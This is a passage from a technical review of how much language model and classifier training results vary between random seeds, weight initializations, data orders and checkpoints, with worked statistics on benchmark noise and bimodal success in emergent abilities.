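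Individual images followed the same pattern. About 36.2% of the networks recognised one particular image and 60.7% recognised another. If these results were independent, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. Jordan also split the test images into two halves and looked for seeds that did well on both. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by 0.02 points, so picking the best seed would have gained almost nothing.

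The main result had two exceptions, which matter more for language models than the result itself does. After four passes through the training images instead of 64, the standard deviation was 0.56 points. The independent part alone would have produced only 0.22, and real differences accounted for most of the rest. Developers usually stop pretraining while the loss is still falling, so language models may be closer to Jordan's short runs than to the long ones. Real differences were also larger on test images unlike the training images. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the standard deviation of the real differences was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The HANS scores of the fine-tuned BERT models fit this pattern, since they vary far too widely for finite-test noise to explain.

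A small spread in the average can also hide a large difference in one skill. Suppose that ten of the ARC-Challenge questions depend on the same fact or trick, and that half the runs have learned it and get all ten right while the other half get all ten wrong. This adds a standard deviation of five questions, or 0.43 points. Combined with independent noise of 0.75 points, it gives a total of about 0.87, the value that Madaan and colleagues observed. One run could therefore have an ability that another completely lacks, and the variation in overall scores would still look like ordinary noise. To find such an ability, researchers would have to group the questions by skill and check whether runs pass or fail each group as a whole.

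Positive covariance doesn't always reflect ability either. On the letter version of MMLU, the standard deviation across runs was 0.49 points for the final scores and averaged 0.57 over all checkpoints, while independent errors could produce at most 0.37. None of the runs could do the task, so the most likely explanation is that each run tended to choose particular letters and the correct answers were not spread evenly over the four.

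### Agreement on individual answers

The fifty *PolyPythias* runs allow a direct check on individual answers. The models have 14 million to 410 million parameters and were all trained on the Pile, a collection of English text with about 300 billion tokens. The seed changes the starting weights and how the training program shuffles documents and packs them into sequences. No model did better than guessing on four of the eight tests, so the evidence that average accuracy is stable comes from the other four.

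The researchers compared the answers of each run with those of the run with seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two runs always choose the same option and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. It settled at about 0.5 roughly 10,000 steps into training and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If each question has four options and the models use them equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so at a kappa of 0.5, two runs with nearly the same score choose different answers to 37.5% of the questions.

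Agreement was higher early in training, peaking at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had only just begun to answer better than chance. Language models rely heavily on simple word frequencies at that stage, and any run would pick up the same frequencies. Agreement then fell as the runs learned more. At step 10,000, a run's answers matched its own final answers only about as well as they matched those of a run with a different seed.

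Kappa also helps to interpret the ARC-Challenge result. If one computes it on whether each answer is right or wrong, and the runs have the same average accuracy, the definitions above give

independent part of the standard deviation = simple sampling error × √(1 − κ)

With a kappa of 0.5, the 1.43 points for ARC-Challenge become 1.01, which is more than the observed 0.87. The observed spread could include a shared difference in ability only if kappa were above about 0.63. The value of 0.5 is only a rough guide, since it comes from much smaller models on other tests and measures agreement on which option the models chose, not just on whether they were right. But it suggests that swapped answers could plausibly explain the whole spread.

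The PolyPythias team looked for unusual runs by flagging any that scored more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size. They found only two, both with 410 million parameters. This rule would flag about five of the 200 scores by chance alone, so two is not many. These runs are convincing outliers because they were also the only ones with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training. But the spikes also mean that the runs are not examples of different abilities at equal loss, since anyone watching the loss would have seen that something had gone wrong.

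Gender bias scores varied considerably between the PolyPythias runs, as they had between the copies of BERT. The PolyPythias team suspects that the tests are unreliable, perhaps because they are small or contain poor questions, and that the models' biases differed less than the scores suggest. This concern partly applies to Winogender too. With 60 occupations, a correlation of around 0.4 has a sampling error of about 0.11, which alone would spread 25 runs over a range of roughly 0.4. Sampling error could therefore explain much, but probably not all, of the range from 0.1 to 0.7 that Sellam and colleagues found.

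### Larger and newer repetitions

Across Allen-Zhu's eight 1.3-billion-parameter runs, scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, by up to 3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 1 to 3 on the other multiple-choice tests. Scores varied more on tests in which the model has to write out an answer. The range was 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which both require finding facts in a document, and 3 to 5 on the rest.

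These figures appear to be gaps between the best and worst run, not standard deviations, which makes them look much larger than those for the seven-billion-parameter models. Eight draws from a normal distribution typically span about 2.8 standard deviations, so a gap of 4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4, and a gap of 1 to 3 points to one between 0.4 and 1.1. After this conversion, most of the multiple-choice results are in line with those of Madaan and colleagues.

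The 4-point gap on LAMBADA is harder to attribute to chance. The test has 5,153 passages, so independent errors can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points and a typical gap of 2 points among eight runs. This suggests that some runs really were better at the task. The gaps on FDA and SWDE suggest the same, because even on a test of 1,000 questions independent errors would typically produce a gap of no more than 4.5 points. However, the runs could differ in how well they follow prompts rather than in how well they find facts. Allen-Zhu points out that models of this size often misunderstand prompts, and a run that is worse at following them would lose points on many questions at once.

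At three billion parameters, single grammatical skills varied far more than the average. The three runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* had different starting weights and data orders and read 21 billion tokens each. Two of the twelve categories of BLiMP, the grammar test, varied much more than its overall score:

| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
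| Average of ten general tests | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| BLiMP, all categories | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| BLiMP, quantifiers (such as "more than three") | 77.8 | 72.4 | 79.3 |
| BLiMP, negative polarity items (such as "ever") | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 |

BLiMP has thousands of sentence pairs in each of these two categories, so if errors were independent, the standard deviation would be less than one point. The gaps of 7 and 8 points must come from models getting many pairs right or wrong together. Seed 2 was the worst of the three on quantifiers but did well on negative polarity items, while seed 1 did the reverse. These differences partly cancelled, so the two seeds' overall grammar scores differed by only half a point.

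Some of this difference between the runs was temporary. Scores in these categories rose and fell by several points from one checkpoint to the next. The researchers averaged six checkpoints from the second half of training, but that still leaves a couple of points of noise. Gaps of 7 or 8 points are larger than that, but three runs are too few to tell how common such gaps are.

This project was testing pre-pretraining, in which a model starts its training on artificial symbol sequences. The technique raised the general average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for the three seeds, so one run would have been enough to detect the benefit. In smaller experiments the benefit was much less dependable. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) measured how many training tokens the technique saved in reaching a given loss, using models with 253 million to 884 million parameters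 that read only about 655 million tokens. The smallest models were tested with 48 combinations of natural language, artificial language and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), with three seeds each. The technique helped with all three seeds in 20 combinations and hurt with all three in 6. In the other 22, whether it helped or hurt depended on the seed. If the technique had no effect, we would expect about 36 mixed results, so the benefit is probably real, but a single run would often have given the wrong answer about whether the technique helped.

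The largest repetition comes from a study of low-precision training, which saves computing power by storing numbers in fewer bits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) used an existing four-bit recipe from NVIDIA to train each of two models three times, to one trillion tokens each time. One model has eight billion parameters, and the other has about 30 billion but uses only about three billion for each token. The recipe rounds some numbers randomly, which gives these runs a source of randomness that ordinary training lacks.

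The final losses of any two runs of the same model differed by at most about 0.06%, which would be 0.0012 nats on a loss of 2 nats. The next table shows the gap between the highest and lowest test scores as a percentage of the highest, with its approximate size in points in brackets.

| Test | 30-billion model: score | Gap among three runs | 8-billion model: score | Gap among three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
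| MMLU | 67.5 | 0.9% (0.6) | 61.0 | 2.2% (1.3) |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.0 | 6.3% (2.8) | 29.7 | 9.8% (2.9) |
| Mathematics, two tests | 79.4 | 4.6% (3.7) | 51.3 | 4.6% (2.4) |
| Common sense, three tests | 77.6 | 1.4% (1.1) | 76.5 | 1.1% (0.8) |
| Programming, two tests | 57.1 | 6.8% (3.9) | 43.4 | 5.6% (2.4) |
| RACE, reading comprehension | 80.8 | 0.7% (0.6) | 77.7 | 1.1% (0.9) |

For mathematics, common sense and programming, the gap is a weighted average of the gaps on the separate tests, so the combined score may have varied less across runs. The programming tests are also short. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so independent errors could easily produce a gap of several points among three runs.

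MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has about 12,000 questions. Independent errors would typically produce a gap of less than 0.8 points among three runs, but the observed gaps were 2.8 and 2.9. This is the best evidence from repeated pretraining that large models with practically the same loss can differ on a particular test by more than finite-test noise. It is less clear what differed between the runs. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering on MMLU-Pro, so a run that more often rambled or failed to state its answer in the expected form would lose points across the whole test, as the model fine-tuned to reason in Greek did. A large difference in general knowledge is unlikely, because the runs of the larger model were only 0.6 points apart on ordinary MMLU.

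Agrusa and colleagues warn that three runs may understate the true variation, but the repeats still kept them from misreading their results. With the larger model, their new recipe scored 4.7% higher on MMLU-Pro than the existing one, and with the smaller model it scored 7.1% lower. Both differences were smaller than the gaps between repeated runs of the existing recipe, so neither is evidence that the new recipe helps or harms.

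## Separating weight initialization, data order and checkpoint

The MultiBERTs and most of the PolyPythias runs differ in both starting weights and data order, so either could cause a difference between two runs. To separate the two effects, researchers hold one factor fixed and vary the other. They also compare checkpoints within a single run, which takes much less compute because developers usually save checkpoints anyway.

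### Twenty runs with one billion parameters

For *Signal and Noise*, David Heineman and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained 20 models with one billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their initial weights, and the other ten only in their data order. The training took about 23,000 GPU-hours. The team scored the intermediate checkpoints as well as the final models, and used the scores to define four measures of how noisy a benchmark is. In the table, U(t) is the score at checkpoint t, and T is the last checkpoint.

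| Measure | How to calculate it | R² with final-checkpoint noise |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization noise | Average each run's last n scores, then take the standard deviation across runs with different starting weights | 0.82 |
| Data-order noise | The same, across runs with different data orders | 0.86 |
| Whole-run checkpoint noise | (1/T) × [Σ \|U(t) − U(t−1)\| − (U(T) − U(0))], within one run | 0.95 |
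| Final-checkpoint noise | Standard deviation of the last n scores within one run | – |

The formula for whole-run noise adds up the size of every change in the score, up or down, subtracts the overall improvement, and divides by the number of checkpoints. This equals twice the sum of the drops divided by the number of checkpoints, so it is zero if the score never drops.

The last column compares the measures across benchmarks, after dividing the standard deviations by the mean score. An R² of 0.82 means that final-checkpoint noise accounts for 82% of the variance in initialization noise across benchmarks. A benchmark whose score fluctuates late in one run therefore also tends to vary between runs. Heineman and colleagues recommend final-checkpoint noise as a substitute for the other measures because it takes less compute, and they use it to judge how far to trust predictions about a 13-billion-parameter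 model.

It works well as a guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but R² says nothing about the relative size of the two kinds of noise. If initialization noise were always three times the final-checkpoint noise, or always a third of it, R² would be 1 in both cases. Some correlation is also built into the method. Averaging n checkpoints shrinks their independent fluctuations but does not remove them, so

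measured initialization variance = lasting variance between runs + (final-checkpoint variance) / n

The team averaged 20 checkpoints, so even if the starting weights had no lasting effect on a benchmark, its measured initialization noise would still be about 22% of its final-checkpoint noise. Dividing both measures by the same mean score further strengthens the correlation between them, because benchmarks with low scores then look noisy on both.

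Having few questions is another shared cause of noise, but not the only one. AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions written by a language model, had the highest checkpoint noise of the six benchmarks the team compared. A sample of 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, had less. If answers to different questions changed independently, the changes would average out almost completely over 30,000 questions, so many of AutoBencher's answers must change together.

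### Checkpoints are not new runs

Accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points, or about 20 of 1,165 questions, across the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter run. Someone who happened to stop one run at its best checkpoint and another at its worst could easily mistake the difference for progress.

The 1.7-point range across checkpoints is still less than one would expect from 30 separate runs. Thirty draws from a normal distribution typically span about four standard deviations, so this range implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. The ten seven-billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of 0.87 on the same test, though those were different models. By the formula that links the spread of scores to Cohen's kappa, a standard deviation of 0.4 requires a kappa of about 0.9 between checkpoints for whether each answer is right, so late checkpoints of one run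 apparently give mostly the same answers. Kappa was about 0.5 between separate PolyPythias runs, though those models were smaller and it measured agreement on which option they chose.

They do so because they share a history. One can split a score into three parts:

score of run i at checkpoint t = recipe average + lasting difference of run i + temporary fluctuation

Final-checkpoint noise measures only the fluctuation between checkpoints within a run, because a lasting difference between runs is the same at every late checkpoint. Suppose half the runs learn three-digit addition and half never do. Late in training, every checkpoint scores near 100% on addition if its run learned the skill and near 0% if it did not. Final-checkpoint noise is then almost zero, while the standard deviation across runs is about 50 points. A high R² across ordinary benchmarks does not rule out such a gap for an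 ability that those benchmarks hardly test.

The tiny models that Yang and Park trained on city positions show how long such differences can last. For 266 of those models, they repeated the fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint, in some cases only a third of the way through pretraining. The resulting scores on questions that mixed the two regions correlated at 0.84 with those from the final checkpoint. Most runs that scored poorly at the earlier checkpoint still scored poorly at the end, so testing more of their checkpoints would not have shown how well a model trained with another seed could score.

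Some developers estimate run-to-run variation by branching one run near its end. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) did this with a 1.6-billion-parameter model, completing the last 10% of its training on three separate sets of text. The three resulting models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten tests. They scored 64.8, 63.1 and 63.4 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and no other test varied more. These differences are a fair estimate of how much the last tenth of the data matters. But all three models had the same starting weights and first 144 billion tokens, so they would share any strengths or gaps the run had developed before the branch.

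### Scatter in the loss

The standard deviation of 0.008 nats that Kim and colleagues found for their 300-million-parameter models came from changing both seeds. They also trained five models with only the starting weights changed and five with only the data order changed:

| What varied | Standard deviation of final loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
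| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two sources contributed separately, their variances would add up, and changing both would give

√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105

The measured value is only 0.0082, but five runs are too few to conclude much from that gap, because the 95% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.024. Still, varying either weight initialization or data order alone produced nearly as much scatter as varying both. It also produced most of the disagreement between models, since Kim and colleagues got most of the benefit of combining several models even when the models differed in only one of the two. Varying data order helped somewhat more than varying initialization.

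In 2026, Liu and colleagues measured how much starting weights and data order each affect training loss in 124-million-parameter models. They smoothed each run's loss, measured the gap between two runs at every step after the initial warm-up, and averaged the gaps over steps and pairs of runs. The average gap was 0.0111 for starting weights and 0.0162 for data order. For normally distributed losses, the average gap between two runs is about 1.13 standard deviations, so these figures correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.010 and 0.014 over training, rather than in the final loss.

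Data order looks more important here, but the comparison is not quite fair. Runs that differ only in their starting weights train on the same text at each step, so a difficult passage raises the loss of both. Runs with different data orders train on different text at each step, so their training losses would differ a little even if the models were equally good. Smoothing reduces this difference but does not remove it. A fairer comparison would test the finished models on the same held-out text, as Kim and colleagues did.

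### Why the parts do not add up

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, ran the same kind of experiment, training a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed. They then tried the smallest change they could make, picking one first-layer weight at random and changing its starting value by a single bit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

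In one such pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after the first pass through the data, by 2.33 after the second and by 10.42 after the third. Both runs ended at about 90%, but as different models. The researchers repeated the experiment with a small language model trained on newspaper text, using a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer:

| What varied | Classifier: standard deviation of loss | Images that two runs label differently | Language model: standard deviation of perplexity | Next words that two runs predict differently |
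|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.0074 | 10.7% | 0.20 | 17.3% |
| Order of examples | 0.0082 | 10.6% | – | – |
| Rounding in the processor's software | 0.0083 | 10.5% | – | – |
| All sources together | 0.0072 | 10.7% | 0.18 | 17.4% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.0068 | 10.6% | 0.19 | 17.7% |

The classifier had one more source of variation, random cropping and flipping of the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.0072. If the variances of the four sources added up, changing all of them would give a standard deviation of 0.0156. The measured 0.0072 is less than half of that, and with 100 runs its error is about 0.0005.

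Summers and Dinneen explain this by the instability of training. Any change to the weights, however small, grows until the runs are about as far apart as if they had started from entirely different weights, so a second source of randomness adds little further variation. The effect appeared even in networks with just one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Without a hidden layer, runs stayed close together, and their final losses differed by only about 0.0000001.

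The language models' perplexity was about 75 with a standard deviation of 0.19, which is a difference in loss of only 0.0025 nats, yet two runs disagreed on the most likely next word about 17% of the time. Even a one-bit change can therefore produce many different predictions at practically the same loss. Most of these disagreements are probably close calls between plausible words, so the 17% figure does not mean that the runs had different skills.

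When the classifier's runs were identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and differed only afterward, their final accuracies varied almost as much as when they differed from the start. The variation shrank gradually as the runs began to differ later. This is another reason to doubt that branching a run at 90% captures the full spread, although language models usually train on most of their text only once and may behave differently.

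A little algebra shows how to interpret experiments that change one source at a time. Let A be the variance that arises because some starting weights are better whatever the data order, B the variance that arises because some data orders are better whatever the weights, and C the variance that depends on the particular combination. Then, on average,

- varying only the weights gives A + C
- varying only the data order gives B + C
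- varying both gives A + B + C

The results of both separate experiments include C, so adding them counts C twice. For Kim and colleagues' models, the measured values imply that A is about 23% of the total variance, B about 14% and C about 63%. These percentages are very uncertain because there were five runs per condition. In the classifier experiment, however, nearly all the variance must come from combinations.

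An experiment that varies only the starting weights may therefore capture nearly all of the total spread, so the ten seven-billion-parameter runs may be a good guide to it even though they all trained on the same text in the same order. Allen-Zhu also found large differences in benchmark scores between 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights.

### Good seeds and good combinations

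If the combination matters most, there may be no set of starting weights that works well with every data order. Jesse Dodge and colleagues looked for one in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) by fine-tuning BERT with every pairing of a set of starting weights for the classifier and a set of data orders. Varying either one while fixing the other gave nearly the full spread of scores. Part of that spread came from failed runs, which on three of the tasks did no better than always giving the most common answer.

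Yang and Park did the same for pretraining. They took ten of their seeds, ranging from the best to the worst, and combined the starting weights of each with the data order of every other. They pretrained all 90 combinations in full and fine-tuned them on the same angle task. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). The best of the ten had originally scored 41%. Its starting weights averaged 15% with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 18% with the other starting weights. The best new combination scored 36%, although the two seeds it came from had scored only 30% and 25%.

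Reusing a seed that once worked well is therefore unlikely to help if anything else in the recipe changes. However, the models are tiny and the task is artificial. The researchers also trained each combination only once, so they cannot tell how much of a score is due to the combination and how much would change if they repeated the run with the same seeds.

The PolyPythias project released 160-million-parameter models, trained on ordinary text, that were meant to separate the effects of starting weights and data order. Three "weight-seed" models were supposed to differ from the original only in their starting weights, and three "data-seed" models only in their data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared runs of this kind to see which sorts of text contributed most at each stage of training. The pattern was highly consistent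 when only the starting weights varied and slightly less consistent when only the data order did.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked the released weight-seed models and found that they have the same starting weights and data order as the original model. The evidence comes from parts of each model that correspond to no real token. Training on text never adjusts these parts, so they still point in their original direction at the end. If the earlier study used these released models, its consistent runs all had the same starting weights, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of changing them.

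The mistake also produced an accidental experiment. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait by training on another model's seemingly unrelated output. This works best when the two models are copies. Traits passed between the weight-seed models much less well than between true copies, so the weight-seed models differed despite having the same starting weights and data order. Rounding differences that grew during training could explain this, but so could an unrecorded difference in how the project trained the models.

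## Experiments with hundreds of runs per model size

With ten runs, researchers can estimate how widely a score varies between seeds, but they can hardly tell whether the scores form one cluster or two. If a training recipe averages 50% on a task, every run may score near 50%, or half the runs may have mastered the task while the other half cannot do it at all. In the second case, the distribution of scores is bimodal.

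Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, looked for such splits by training small models up to 250 times per size. (The study appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 under the title *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.) They used four tasks:

| Task | Runs per setting | Training material | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | Numbers of up to 35 digits | Numbers of 40 digits |
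| Counting | 250 | Sequences of up to 30 numbers | Sequences of 60 numbers |
| Multiple choice | 20 to 80 | News text mixed with exam questions | MMLU |
| Forming questions | 80 | Sentences that fit two rules | Sentences that fit only the correct rule |

The addition and counting experiments involved training about 5,800 models in all. An addition run took up to six hours on one GPU and a counting run up to two, so the total was at most about 23,000 GPU-hours. *Signal and Noise* used about as much GPU time for 20 models with a billion parameters each.

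### Adding and counting past the training length

In the addition task, a small transformer learns to add from examples and then has to add longer numbers than it has ever seen. Two changes to the format make this feasible. The model writes the answer backwards, starting with the units, so that it can work out each carry from what it has just written. Each digit also has a label, called an index hint, so that the model can match up the digits that belong together. The sum 34 + 28 = 62 looks like this:

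a0 3 a1 4 + a0 2 a1 8 > a1 2 a0 6

The label a0 marks the tens and a1 the units. In the counting task, the model reads two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write 5 6 7 8 9.

Both tasks come from earlier work on length generalization, the ability to handle longer problems than those in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for counting that works at any length. The model finds the two numbers in the prompt, writes the first, and keeps adding one to the last number it wrote until it reaches the second. Other rules also fit the training examples but fail on longer ones. When every training sequence had the same length, the models did not generalize to longer sequences at all. When the training sequences varied in length up to 50 numbers, the models counted through sequences of 100 almost perfectly. For reverse-order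 addition, the researchers trained 20 models at each training length, and most, but not all, could add 50-digit numbers once the training examples went beyond 40 digits.

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained ten 25-million-parameter models to add numbers of up to 40 digits, using the same data order but different starting weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and added perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. On longer numbers, of up to 100 digits, some were nearly perfect and others did badly. The researchers also combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders, and some sets did well with every order. They suggest that some starting weights may be "lucky". Yang and Park found no sign of lucky weights in their 90 combinations, and three sets are too few to tell whether they exist.

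The argument that a rare ability hardly affects the loss applies especially strongly to these tasks, because sums of 40 digits never occur in the training data. A rule that works on longer sums therefore has no advantage in training loss over one that doesn't. The argument applies less strongly to ordinary pretraining text, which contains at least a few examples of most things that people test.

### Two clusters of runs

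Zhao and colleagues trained addition models in 14 sizes and counting models in 12 sizes. They varied the depth (the number of layers) and the width (the number of attention heads per layer) separately. Attention heads let a model look back at earlier tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the models range from about 0.2 million to 50 million parameters. The researchers trained every model until it had mastered the input lengths used in training.

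The smallest addition models all failed on 40-digit numbers. At many of the larger sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. The test had 64,000 sums, so sampling error is at most about 0.2 percentage points and cannot have produced the clusters. The runs also formed two clusters on counting, where the test had no sampling error because it covered every possible sequence of 60 consecutive numbers in the model's vocabulary.

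If p is the success probability, s the average score of the successful runs and f that of the failed ones, then

mean score = p × s + (1 − p) × f

The most common score behaves differently. It stays near f while failures are in the majority and moves to s when successes are, at least if the two clusters are about equally tight. Take four model sizes with made-up success probabilities, where failed runs score 5% and successful ones 95%:

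| Model size | Success probability | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 23% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Largest | 80% | 77% | 95% |

The mean rises by 18 points from each size to the next, while the most common score jumps by 90 points between the second and third sizes. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in their addition models. The most common accuracy rose sharply at a certain size, but the mean, the share of runs that succeeded and the average accuracy of those runs rose more gradually around that size. They counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the sums right.

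With the probabilities in the table, a researcher with one run per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 95%, which could come at any of the three steps. There is a 39% chance that a larger model does worse than a smaller one, and an 8% chance that all four models score the same. The success probability rises equally smoothly in all three cases.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with their own runs. They took all the counting models with the same seed number, one per size, and plotted their scores as a curve. To compare the curves, they used two measures from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests:

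linearity = (highest score − lowest score) / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model size to the next. Both measures are negative if the best score comes at a smaller size than the worst. If a curve climbs evenly, both equal the number of steps. If it is flat except for one jump, the median step is tiny, which makes breakthroughness very large. Seed 93 had the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the most even, though both used the same data and settings.

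These two curves are the extremes of 250, so most seeds would look less striking. A seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each point on a seed's curve is in effect a new random draw, and seed 93 is not special. A curve jumps when the run at one model size falls in the low cluster and the run at the next size falls in the high one.

### The smallest size that can succeed

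Successful runs first appeared at smaller model sizes than the jump in the most common score. Among the six-layer addition models, they appeared when the width went from one attention head to two. Among the models with eight heads, they appeared when the depth reached three layers. Most runs still failed at those sizes, and success became the most common result only in larger models.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the model size at which the high cluster first appears as the minimum capacity for the task, below which no run can learn it. In the counting experiments, for example, every run with a single-layer model handled the training lengths almost perfectly but failed on 60 numbers, however wide the model was.

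To measure how the whole distribution changed with size, they used the Wasserstein distance between the scores at each size and those of the largest model. With 200 runs at both sizes, this is the root mean square of the gaps between scores when both sets are sorted and paired in order. The distance dropped sharply when successful runs first appeared and changed more gradually around the size where the most common score jumped. The high cluster therefore seems to appear suddenly and then gain runs slowly. But going from one head to two roughly quadruples the number of parameters, and there is no size in between, so the experiment cannot show how sudden the start is.

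With only a few runs per model size, it is easy to miss the smallest size at which any runs succeed. If one run in ten succeeds, it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. If all 200 runs fail, the success probability is very likely below 1.5%. Estimating the probability precisely also takes many runs. For a success probability of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 runs and about 7 with 200.

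On the counting task, the cluster of failing runs disappeared at the greatest widths and depths, but on addition some runs still failed at the largest sizes.

Larger models could even be less likely to succeed. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer counting models, mean accuracy first fell and then recovered. The mean among successful runs (here, those above 50%) kept rising, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding. Adding layers caused no such dip. Large language models have shown similar U-shaped curves on tasks submitted to a contest for finding things that larger models do worse. The counting result suggests checking whether such a decline reflects lower accuracy in every run or only a smaller share of successful runs. Part of the dip in the counting models may be due to the learning rate, which seems to have been the same at every width, although wider networks often need a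 lower one.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Researchers disagreed about sudden jumps in ability before anyone studied how they vary between seeds. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is q⁴⁰, which is 1.5% for q = 0.9, 45% for q = 0.98 and 96% for q = 0.999. Steady progress on single digits then looks like a sudden jump if only perfect answers count.

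The same objection applies to clusters of runs. If q varied smoothly from run to run, for example between 0.8 and 0.999, many runs would have exact-match accuracy near zero and others near 100%, so one broad cluster could look like two. There is some reason to worry about this, because Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that over 90% of their models' mistakes on 100-digit sums involved a single wrong digit, excluding two runs that got almost nothing right.

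Researchers had already tried giving partial credit. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that popularised the term, reports three writing tasks on which larger models improved abruptly under every available measure, including ones that reward partly correct answers. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects that partial credit can be misleading in arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and the model writes 2724, only one token is wrong, but the number is off by 7,000.

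Zhao and colleagues instead used the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and within each answer they looked at the weakest point:

minimum probability = (1/n) × Σ minᵢ P(xᵢ | x₀ … xᵢ₋₁)

For each of the n test examples, the metric takes the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct token, then sums these values. It uses the minimum because errors are rare and an average over the whole answer would hide them. For example, if a model gives 0.99 to 39 correct digits and 0.3 to the remaining one, the average is 0.97 but the minimum is 0.3. The metric has no cut-off, so a slightly better model always gets a slightly better score.

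The clusters remained, more clearly on addition than on counting. The measure itself could have produced them, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and runs can crowd near both limits. Zhao and colleagues also used the highest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the examples. Loss has no upper limit, so poor runs can spread out. The addition runs still formed two clusters at the sizes where accuracy had split most clearly. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out and formed a low, wide bump. At the size with the clearest split, about a quarter of the runs had failed.

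A smoothed curve can have bumps by chance, especially with few runs, so researchers also need a statistical test. Hartigan's dip test starts from the share of runs that score at or below each value. It compares this with the closest distribution that has a single peak, and the dip is the largest remaining difference:

dip = min over single-peaked G of [max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|]

F(x) is the observed share of runs at or below x, and G(x) is the share under a single-peaked distribution. Two tight clusters of equal size that lie far apart give a dip of 0.25, the largest possible. The test estimates how often samples from a distribution without separate clusters would give a dip at least as large as the observed one. In the question-forming experiment, the dip was statistically significant on a continuous measure. This makes it unlikely that the split is an accident of smoothing or scoring,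 though the test does not show how many clusters there are or what causes them.

### Multiple-choice questions in a pretrained model

To get closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues used Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They could not pretrain these models many times, so they gave new random weights to the last attention layer and to the output layer, which turns the model's internal values into token probabilities. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU. They repeated this with up to 80 reinitializations per setting, but only 20 for each mixture at the larger size.

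Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden gains on MMLU to its format, which requires a model to answer with one of four letters. Madaan and colleagues' ten runs ended before the models learned that format, so the runs could not show whether the seed made a difference.

In the Qwen experiment, the runs with 0.5 billion parameters and 10% MMLU questions in the mixture split into separate clusters by score. With 1.5 billion parameters, every run scored at chance (25%) or better, but the scores still formed clusters.

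The loss on MMLU questions also had clusters, including some that were not visible in accuracy. This is the opposite of what the scoring objection predicts. One reason may be that guessing runs all score about 25%, whether they spread their probability evenly over the answer letters or put most of it on wrong ones, while their losses differ. The extra clusters appeared mainly in the smaller model with 5% MMLU questions and in the larger model. Some of the clusters at the larger size may be due to chance, though, because there were only 20 runs per mixture.

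The training loss, by contrast, had a single smooth, nearly symmetrical peak across 80 seeds. This is the study's most direct evidence that one ability can split between seeds without the split showing in the overall loss. It is also consistent with how little a rare ability contributes to the loss. If 10% of the training text consists of exam questions and each question has about 100 tokens, only one token in 1,000 is an answer letter. A difference of 1 nat on those letters would change the loss by 0.001, well below the scatter of 0.008 that Kim and colleagues found between seeds.

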